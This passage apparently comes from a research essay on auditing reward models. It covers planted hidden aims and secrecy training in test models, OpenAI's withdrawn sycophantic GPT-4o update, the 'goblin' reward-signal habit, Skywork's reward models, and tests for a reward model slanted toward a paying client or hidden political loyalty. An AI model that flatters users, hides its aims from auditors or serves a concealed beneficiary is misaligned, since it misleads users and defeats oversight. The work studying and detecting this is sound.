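Detection rates from planted aims may not apply to aims that arise in ordinary training. Marks and colleagues raised this problem because real training data may never state an aim in words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that models trained on one narrow topic are unrealistically easy to detect, which makes them poor tests of auditing methods. The AuditBench results partly support this concern. The investigator with the best tool identified 82.6% to 86.6% of behaviours in models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared after the stronger form of secrecy training.

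*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) suggests that models with a planted aim can be easier or harder to audit than real ones. It examined whether published test models, which researchers call "model organisms", still worked normally apart from the planted behaviour. In one set of 80, chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's, and the written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the base model's. Some of these models could answer yes or no according to their hidden rule but gave no explanation when asked, so questioning them was less useful than questioning a real chatbot would be.

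The three researchers also compared this damage with how easily tools could read the planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) had found that results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers train the test models. Among 19 models from that paper, one tool revealed the behaviour better in the less damaged ones (a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge). In medical models with a planted bias about patients' race, the bias was again easier to read in the less damaged ones. A bias about gender, however, was harder to read in models that kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, so the damage may not be the cause. Nobody can directly measure how often inspectors detect natural aims, because any count leaves out the ones they missed.

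### Lessons for inspecting reward models

All of these studies examined policies. Even in Anthropic's game, the reward model was simulated, and nobody inspected it. Their lessons don't all carry over equally well to reward models, mainly because an ordinary reward model returns a score instead of text.

Training a reward model to hide its preferences would achieve little, since it scores whatever text it receives and can't refuse a question or change the subject. If the teams had received a reward model with the 47 preferences, they could have exposed one immediately by scoring two lasagne recipes that were identical except for chocolate in one of them. They could also have measured the rule against admissions by comparing the scores of an answer that blames flawed training and one that doesn't. A developer who wanted to hide a preference in a reward model would have to confine it to certain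 prompts.

But an inspector can't ask a reward model about its aims either. If given the question "Which company do you favour?" and the answer "Shell", it returns a score for how strongly it rewards that answer, whether or not the answer is true. Teams 2 and 3 got their leads from text that the policy wrote, and an ordinary reward model writes none. Guessing a reward model's aim is therefore harder than guessing a policy's, but checking the guess is much easier. Generative reward models are an exception because they write out their reasoning before scoring. An inspector could question them, and a developer could train them to conceal things.

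Training data is probably useful for inspecting reward models too, but the searches that worked in the game may not be. Preference data can be slanted without containing any sentence that states the aim. An inspector would instead have to count which features appear more often in winning answers than in losing ones. Diff Mining needs the policy and its base model, because an ordinary reward model has no next-word scores. A rough counterpart to amplification is to train a policy hard against a reward model, which exaggerates the features the reward model scores highly. In Baumgärtner's experiments, after a few rounds of this training, nearly every top-scoring answer praised a company.

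An inspector with both models could list the policy's odd habits, as Team 2 did, and test each one on the reward model. This would show whether training had rewarded each habit directly, the question that hindered Team 4. In Anthropic's game, the simulated reward model would have rewarded 47 of the habits and neither rewarded nor penalised the other five, including the extra verse in poems. Those five would have shown that the policy had learned something beyond what the reward model rewarded, and an inspector with only the reward model could not have discovered them.

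## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The public had no reward model to inspect, only a few sentences about the update and a long document on how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and then explained what it thought had gone wrong in training.

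### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) noted that the company published no official list of changes. OpenAI said that the new version saved memories differently, was better at science and mathematics, and steered conversations toward "productive results". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but conceded that it still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

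Users soon posted examples. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes screenshots in which ChatGPT appeared to tell one person it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication and to reassure another who had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that ChatGPT praised the potential of a "soggy cereal cafe".

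A screenshot is weak evidence because it may leave out the user's earlier instructions. But OpenAI was monitoring the new version, and by Sunday it had also concluded that the model was too flattering. That night it changed the system prompt, the developer's instructions placed before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

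OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was an update from late March, and one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Anyone who relied on the company's description would have thought the rollback ended the problem.

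### What OpenAI said about its reward signals

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It presented users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training. In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI called them an additional reward signal that the update had introduced. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to be the first time the company had used the ratings as a reward. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but neither explains this.

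According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the company's published principles and whether users like it. The April update combined the signal based on user ratings with changes to memory, fresher data and other adjustments. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

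OpenAI hasn't described the primary signal or published any weights. The simplest way to combine signals is to add them up:

total reward = w₁ × r₁(answer) + w₂ × r₂(answer) + …

Each r is one signal's score and each w is its weight. The table uses invented numbers to show how two harmless-looking changes can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one. The new ratings signal has a weight of 0.3 and scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. Another training change halves the candid answer's lead on the primary signal. The last column applies the policy formula at β = 5 to a base model that gives the two answers equally often.

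| Change to training | Total reward for candour minus total reward for flattery | Share of candid answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 99% |
| Ratings signal only | 0.4 | 88% |
| Weaker primary signal only | 0.5 | 92% |
| Both | −0.1 | 38% |

A developer who tested each change separately would find candour preferred in every test. OpenAI tested its adjustments separately before combining them, but it also evaluated the combined model.

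User ratings may favour flattery because someone who clicks thumbs-up on praise for a business plan has usually seen no other answer, whereas a rater who compares two answers can see a franker one beside the flattering one. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

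This explanation comes only from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part". Retraining the same model without the ratings signal would test it directly, but OpenAI published no such experiment and outsiders can't run one.

### Why the company's tests did not stop the release

OpenAI checked the update with automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. The evaluation results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

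The user trial had a different weakness. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and how much people used the chatbot. Training had already rewarded the model for good ratings, so good ratings in the trial could not show that this reward was a mistake.

A short trial may also favour flattery that people later dislike. One observer quoted by Fortune suggested that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. This fits OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

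Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees who spoke to the New York Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

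OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to explain known limitations when it announces updates. These measures would give outsiders better descriptions of updates, but they did not include publishing any reward signal.

OpenAI has since developed a test that can find faults nobody has named in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders estimate how common each known kind will be. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13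 cases, compared with 7 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

Applied in hindsight, the audit found one new fault that had reached users, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This fault was fairly common, so finding it is limited evidence that the audit would find subtler ones. The audit's frequency estimates can also be far off. It predicted this fault in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2.

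Outsiders can run a weaker version on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With it, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders would still need access to the new model before its release, and they would learn what the model does but not which reward signal caused it.

### The published aim

Two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) issued a new version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A section titled "Don't be sycophantic" tells the model not to change its stance solely to agree with the user, and to act as a "firm sounding board" when people ask for criticism. Another passage rules out white lies. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, which covered an earlier, much expanded version, had already reported that the company wanted less sycophancy.

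A careful reader of the Spec would therefore have expected the update to do the opposite. OpenAI's explanation implies that the reward contained a hidden preference for flattery, at least on some prompts, though nobody outside OpenAI has measured the reward's scores.

OpenAI did warn in the Spec's overview that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, but the warning does not identify which principles a particular model breaks. The Spec describes a goal, while the reward signals and their weights determined what the model learned. People outside the company could discover the difference only by using the model after its release.

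### What a published reward model would have allowed

During reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers that no user has rated, so OpenAI presumably trained a reward model to predict user ratings. If OpenAI had published that reward model before releasing the update, outsiders could have tested how often it scored answers that agreed with a mistaken user above answers that corrected the mistake.

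They could also have used the Spec, which gives acceptable and unacceptable answers to the same prompts. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the traditional syllable pattern. The acceptable answer mentions the pattern and suggests an improvement, while the unacceptable one only praises the poem. Scoring both would show which one the network scores higher. The acceptable answer is about three times as long, so an inspector would first have to write versions of equal length.

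If the ratings network had failed these tests, that alone would not have shown that the update was sycophantic, because another signal might have outweighed it, as OpenAI says its primary signal used to do. An outsider with only the primary signal could have found that it penalised flattery and wrongly concluded that the update was safe.

With all the signals and their weights, the calculation would be simple. If OpenAI adds the signals up, the bias strengths add up in the same way:

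total bias strength = w₁ × bias strength₁ + w₂ × bias strength₂ + …

In the invented example, flattery has a bias strength of −1 in the primary signal and +2 in the ratings signal, so training rewards flattery once the ratings signal has more than half the primary signal's weight. When the other change halves the primary signal's advantage for candour, this limit falls to a quarter, and a weight of 0.3 is enough for training to reward flattery. An inspector who had both signals but not the weights could still publish the limit and ask the company whether the ratings signal's relative weight exceeded it.

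Lamparth and colleagues showed that a trained policy also depends on its starting model, so even the full set of signals would leave some uncertainty. OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and the Sunday-night change showed that the system prompt affects it too. A test of the reward would have given an early warning, but the model itself would still have needed testing.

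### A later case: goblins

OpenAI later traced another odd habit to a specific reward signal and published more of the evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and some users also noticed it.

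OpenAI found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The researchers then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

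This is close to the comparisons that outsiders run on public reward models, and it identified the signal much more directly than anything OpenAI published about GPT-4o. But the outputs were not counterfactual pairs, so an answer with a goblin in it may also have been more playful throughout, which is what the signal was meant to reward. The 76.2% figure also measures only how often the signal favoured these outputs, not by how much.

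OpenAI applied the reward signal only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, the model writes more such answers, and some of them become examples for later training. A search of the example data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other overused creatures.

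An inspector with the Nerdy reward signal could have confirmed a suspicion about goblins in minutes, but would have expected the effect to be limited to 2.5% of responses. The inspector would also have found it hard to suspect goblins without first seeing the model's answers.

Outsiders got their clearest clue from a 28 April post by the academic Ethan Mollick, included in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). Mollick pointed to a line about goblins in the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and guessed that without that line the model would mention them a lot. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

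By then OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its outputs mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. The line Mollick noticed was a temporary remedy for a preference the model had already learned.

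## What published descriptions and preference data reveal

Companies that keep their reward models private still publish a good deal about them. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution, a list of principles that it also uses in training. Companies publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release, and developers of open reward models write technical reports on their data and methods. A few also release the preference data. Reading these takes much less work than inspecting a reward model, so it matters how many of the model's preferences a careful reader could predict from them.

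### Skywork's report on its own reward models

Skywork has published a series of reward models and a long report on how it built them. Outsiders have inspected some of the models closely, so a reader can compare the report with the scores the models give.

According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the company gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million of them for training. In over 99% of the pairs, language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both. About 73% of the prompts asked for information or for help with code, and over 95% of the pairs were in English.

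People checked labels only in the first stage of the work, which covered fewer than a million pairs. For the rest, Skywork relied on language models and its own earlier reward models, roughly as follows:

1. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's existing label, the pair passes without further review.
2. If it disagrees, a group of language models decides, after reading similar pairs that people have labelled.
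3. A separate reward model, trained only on pairs that people had checked, also has to agree with the label.

The judge models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and later Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2. Skywork's researchers noticed strong biases in individual judges and combined the judgments of several to reduce the effect of those biases.

An inspector can use these details to decide what to test. One possibility is that the reward model favours the companies that made the judges, since language models often have favourite brands. Another is that the filter amplified the early reward model's preferences, because it examines labels more closely when they conflict with those preferences. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only one answer has some irrelevant feature. That answer won half the pairs, but the early reward model always scores it higher. The 500 pairs it won pass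 without review. The other 500 go to the judges, who might reject 40% of the labels and leave 300. Answers with the feature now win 62.5% of the remaining pairs, and a reward model fitted to them would score the feature about 0.5 points higher. The check in step 3 would prevent this only if the reward model trained on human labels didn't share the preference. Skywork's researchers acknowledge that filtering with models makes some bias unavoidable, and they leave to future work the question of why particular pairs were dropped.

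The report's main claim about unwanted preferences is "resistance to stylistic biases". The evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one. Both answers have the same style in the normal setting, but the wrong answer is better presented in the hard setting.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, same style | Correct answer wins, wrong answer better presented | Loss (points) |
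|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters (the best earlier model on this test that isn't generative) | 80.0% | 54.0% | 26.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 78.0% | 54.8% | 23.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen, 8 billion | 85.7% | 70.1% | 15.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8 billion | 95.0% | 86.5% | 8.5 |

The claim holds for the large Llama-based model compared with what came before, but it is much weaker for the smallest model, which loses nearly as much as the older one.

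Even the Llama-based model has strong preferences about style, including the one Wang and colleagues found for triple spaces between words. This doesn't contradict the benchmark result, because RM-Bench measures whether correctness outweighs style, while a counterfactual pair measures whether style changes the score when the content stays the same. A policy trained on a reward model that ranks most correct answers first can still learn to write strangely.

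The report's account of factual accuracy has a similar gap. The Llama-based model scored 84.6 on the factuality part of RewardBench 2, up from 69.9 for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. Yet the same model strongly favours invented details when users ask about events that never happened, a preference the benchmark score does not reveal.

Skywork ran one test that resembles an outside inspection. The researchers took pairs containing personal information, removed the information or swapped it for neutral placeholders, and found that the reward models still ranked at least 99.4% of the pairs correctly. They concluded that the models don't rely on personal details. The test is limited because the pairs came from Skywork's own data collection, so the models may have seen many of them in training. The scores could also have changed while the rankings stayed correct. The same procedure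 would work for company names. As the researchers describe them, none of the seven benchmarks in the report tests whether the scores favour a company.

In an appendix on limitations, the researchers warn that a single reward model "may inherently favor certain response types over others". This is true of every reward model, so it wouldn't help a reader guess what this one favours.

### What a specification leaves open

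Unlike technical reports, which describe how a developer built a system, specifications describe how it should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far OpenAI's Model Spec determines what a chatbot should do in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. Several of them worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the team chose the Spec because it was then the only detailed public specification.

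They began with 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs of them. Language models wrote requests in which the two values pull in different directions. They also wrote versions in which the user already leans one way, which brought the total to over 410,000. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. Twelve chatbots answered, and a language model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as

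disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations of the ratings, one for each value

and counted 1.5 or more as high. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole Spec and judged whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it. The table uses the majority verdict on 1,000 requests of each kind, and an answer counts as flagged if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

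| | Random requests | Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five answers flagged | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| All five answers flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and the judges flag all of them, there may be no answer that satisfies the Spec. The researchers read such cases and found real conflicts. For example, one principle tells the model to "assume best intentions", while the safety rules restrict information that could do harm. If a request has both a legitimate and a dangerous use, complying and refusing each violate one of these. Some of the flagged cases could instead be faults that all five models share, since OpenAI trained them all. The requests were designed to cause trouble, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use.

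The judges disagreed among themselves as well. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Any two of them agreed about 72% of the time on average, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) ≈ (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

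A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. The judge o3 found no false statements and passed it. Claude flagged it because it considered leaving out well-established theories a failure of accuracy. The Spec doesn't say whether an omission counts as one.

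One of the Spec's principles, "don't have an agenda", would presumably forbid a chatbot from steering users toward its maker's products. But the researchers also describe two answers to a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one stressing fairness and the other the market. The researchers judged that both broke the principle. If an ordinary opinion about pricing counts as an agenda, a reader can't tell from the text how slight a commercial tilt would have to be for OpenAI to accept it.

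### How principles turn into labels

A list of principles also doesn't show how much weight each one carries. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of how its model used an earlier version of the constitution in training. The model drew one principle each time it compared two answers, and "it does not look at every principle every time". The number of principles on a subject therefore matters. If two principles favour different answers and the model draws each equally often, half of the labels go each way and a reward model learns no preference. If the list instead contains three versions of one principle and one version of the other, it would look much the same to a reader, but the answer favoured by the first principle would win 75% of the time and score about 1.1 points higher.

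Buyl's group measured how often principles conflict in real preference data. They took 21 principles from an earlier project that collected them from the public, and had GPT-4o say which of two answers each principle favours, if either. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
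- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of response pairs in two public safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Somebody has to decide which principle takes priority in those cases, and the researchers call this freedom "alignment discretion". Where the principles agreed, human raters still chose against the consensus in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

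The raters had never seen these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely left them to use their own intuitions about what was harmless, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. The result shows that a sensible list of principles can be a poor guide to the preferences recorded in the labels.

The researchers then ranked the principles by how often each one won a conflict. In the Anthropic data, the raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. The researchers repeated the ranking for reward models trained on the data and for policies trained against those reward models. The table's last column shows the share of principle pairs that a model ranks in the opposite order from the raters. Identical rankings would give 0%, and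 unrelated rankings would give 50%.

| | Chose against a consensus | Distance from the raters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 policy before reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 policy after | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Mistral policy before reinforcement learning | 8.0% | 39.1% |
| Mistral policy after | 9.1% | 43.9% |

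The reward models' preferences were fairly close to the raters'. Training against the reward models did not bring the policies any closer to the raters, and the small changes are within the margin of error. However, the researchers measured a policy's preferences by asking it which of two answers was better. A policy may write answers that its reward model scores highly and still choose differently when asked to compare two answers, so the table doesn't show that training failed to change what the policies write.

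### What preference data adds

Preference data contains the examples the reward model learned from, so it is more specific than a statement of aims, though it is less direct evidence than the model itself. Nobody can read millions of pairs, but two methods summarise them in plain language without starting from a list of suspected preferences.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works backwards from preference labels to a written constitution. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar rules, has the language model apply each remaining rule to the data, and keeps those that best reproduce the original labels. On small artificial datasets built from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the constitutions often came close to those rules.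 The researchers also reversed the labels in a set of human judgements and derived a constitution from 65 of the pairs. With this constitution, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without it.

The method found familiar preferences in real data. In Chatbot Arena data, a rule favouring overly long answers matched 57.1% of the choices it applied to. A rule favouring numbered lists matched 62.3% there and 73.4% in AlpacaEval's human judgements.

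Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, apply a sparse autoencoder to preference data instead of a reward model's internals. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train the autoencoder to rebuild the difference from a few of 32 features. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

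| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's public data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Developers often mix such datasets, and a reader given only their names wouldn't know that raters in one punished refusals while raters in another punished compliance with dangerous requests. When the researchers relabelled the harmful Chatbot Arena examples, the resulting reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

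On average, the 32 features captured about two thirds of what a reward model trained on the same data could predict about the raters' choices. The rest could include many smaller preferences. Both methods look for patterns that affect many pairs, so they are poorly suited to finding a preference for one company. By default, Inverse Constitutional AI discards any rule that applies to less than 10% of the data. In the experiments that planted praise of companies such as Shell, altered pairs made up 4.6% of one dataset and 1% of the other, so a rule about Shell would probably be discarded. Findeis and colleagues skipped that filter when searching for biases and generated rules from a sample of 1,000 pairs. A sample of that size would contain about ten altered pairs if 1% of the data were altered, but only one or two if 0.14% were, which was enough to create a preference for lists.

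Conditional preferences are even harder to detect. Movva and colleagues analyse only the two answers, because including the prompt didn't improve their predictions. If a company's name helped an answer win only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, the effect would be averaged over all prompts and might disappear.

Both groups also stress that their results are correlations, which don't show why the raters chose as they did, and several constitutions can explain the same labels equally well. A reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects the raters' reasons.

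Preference data also cannot reveal preferences about features that never differ between the two answers in a pair. If the answers in each pair either both mention a company or both omit it, the labels contain no preference about that company. The reward model may still have inherited one from its base model.

A reward model can disagree with the data it was trained on. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus Anthropic's public preference data. They scored all 160,800 pairs in the Anthropic data with both. The first version agreed with the human label in 57% of pairs and the second in 74%. The second version scored the rejected answer higher in the remaining 26%, including some pairs that the first had ranked correctly (8% of all pairs).

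Much of that 26% is probably noise in the labels. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the same pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions also agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with them. A person reading the pairs in the second group would also have trouble picking the right answer.

The comparison also shows that reading one dataset can miss where a preference came from. Before training on the Anthropic data, harmless answers scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, other things being equal. Afterwards they scored 2.09 points higher, as the data's purpose would suggest. But eloquent answers already had a 1.40-point advantage before that training and kept 0.81 points of it, so that preference did not originate in the Anthropic data.

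### The case for descriptions

Published descriptions leave out a lot, but they record what the developer meant to do, which neither the scores nor the preference data contain. Without a statement of intent, we couldn't say that the developer failed to do what it had promised.

A description can also cover every training signal, while a published reward model covers only one. The Model Spec applies to the finished chatbot, whichever signal shaped it, so users could fault OpenAI for GPT-4o's flattery without knowing anything about its reward signals.

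Specific promises are the most useful because outsiders can test them. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Many people would prefer the refusal, but the Spec's principles include "no topic is off limits", and in one of its examples the model should write a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns. Anyone can run the request and see that the response doesn't match the Spec, and OpenAI then has to change the model, change the text or explain the difference. Skywork's warning that a reward model may favour some types of answer is too vague to test this way.

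Developers choose what to promise in their published descriptions, so a developer with something to hide can leave the subject out. The European Union's AI Act removes some of that choice. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document, among other things, what the model is designed to optimise for. They have to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities if asked, but the public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training.

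## Whether inspection would expose a reward model built to serve its maker or a client

A developer that slanted its reward model toward itself or a paying client probably wouldn't say so in a technical report, so an inspector would have to find the slant in the scores, the preference data or the trained policy. The difficulty depends mostly on how well the inspector can guess in advance who benefits and on which prompts.

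### A beneficiary the inspector suspects

The easiest case is a reward model that always favours a party the inspector already has in mind. The maker itself is always an obvious candidate. The inspector could proceed as follows:

1. Collect answers to several hundred varied prompts that praise the suspected company, and make twins in which a rival's name replaces it.
2. Do the same with critical answers, since some planted preferences favour any mention of a name. Include answers that name no company, since a planted preference can spill over to rivals.
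3. Score everything with the suspect reward model and calculate the bias strength for the name.
4. Repeat step 3 with reward models that other developers trained on other data, and compare.

Swapping one name for another in an answer changes almost nothing else, so it avoids most of the problems that rewriting causes. A slant as strong as the ones Baumgärtner and colleagues planted would be obvious.

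The comparison in step 4 will miss any preference that the comparison models share with the model being inspected. Fein and colleagues point out that a few families of language models dominate the open preference data, so any reward model trained on it probably favors their style. The name test misses a preference for the style of the maker's chatbot, like the one that Tong and colleagues planted.

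### A beneficiary nobody has named

An inspector who doesn't know who benefits can run the same test on a long list of names. A standard formula gives the number of pairs that each name needs:

pairs per name = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

Here d is the size of the preference, measured in standard deviations of the score differences between twins. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the inspector will tolerate, and z₂ on how often the test should catch a real preference. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, d = 0.25 is a preference of half a point.

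For a single name, a 5% false alarm rate gives z₁ = 1.64 and a 90% detection rate gives z₂ = 1.28, so about 137 pairs are enough. With 1,000 names, the same false alarm rate would flag about 50 innocent ones. The inspector can avoid this by dividing the 5% equally among the names, which leaves each with 0.005% and raises z₁ to 3.89:

pairs per name = ((3.89 + 1.28) / 0.25)² ≈ 430

Wang and colleagues used the same correction to filter their candidate biases, and thought it might be too strict.

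The whole list needs 430,000 pairs, or 860,000 scores, which one machine scoring 50 answers a second would finish in under five hours. A list of a million names would need only about 700 pairs per name, because z₁ grows slowly with the length of the list. Not knowing the beneficiary is therefore a small obstacle, as long as its name is on the list.

Interpreting the results is harder than collecting them, because this test shows only that a preference differs from zero, and ordinary models have many preferences about companies. Parikh found that in 26 of 42 product categories, the brand that language models recommended differed from the one they named first. For example, they named Google first but recommended DuckDuckGo, and named WhatsApp first but recommended Signal. If reward models have similar preferences, the inspector could flag hundreds of names, and collecting more pairs would only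 add smaller and less important ones to the list.

Comparing the model with a clean reward model removes the preferences that both share, but it also adds the clean model's noise. If the two models' score differences vary independently, testing each name takes about 860 pairs instead of 430. The inspector can then look up which of the remaining names belong to the developer's investors, customers or advertisers.

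Finding an unknown beneficiary is much harder for someone who can only talk to the trained policy. Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. On new conversations of this kind, the models did so about 70% of the time. The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models, with auditors who knew different amounts:

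| What the auditor knew | Detection rate across the five methods |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden aims or loyalties | 0% |
| Also the kind of user that triggers the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0–17%, depending on method and model size |

When auditors knew both the politician's name and the condition that triggered the loyalty, they could detect it by swapping in other names. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter model behaved loyally toward the right politician in 18% of attempts and toward four others in 4–8%. These samples were small, and the researchers didn't test methods that use the weights. Still, knowing the name mattered more than knowing the condition. A reward model would have been easier to start inspecting, because it scores any text it is given, including text about the politician.

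### A preference that applies to few prompts

Suppose the reward model favours the client on only 1% of prompts, and the inspector doesn't know which. Averaged over all prompts, the preference is 100 times smaller. Because the formula divides by d², the number of pairs needed rises 10,000-fold, to about 4.3 million for each name and 4.3 billion for the list. The same machine would need more than five years instead of five hours.

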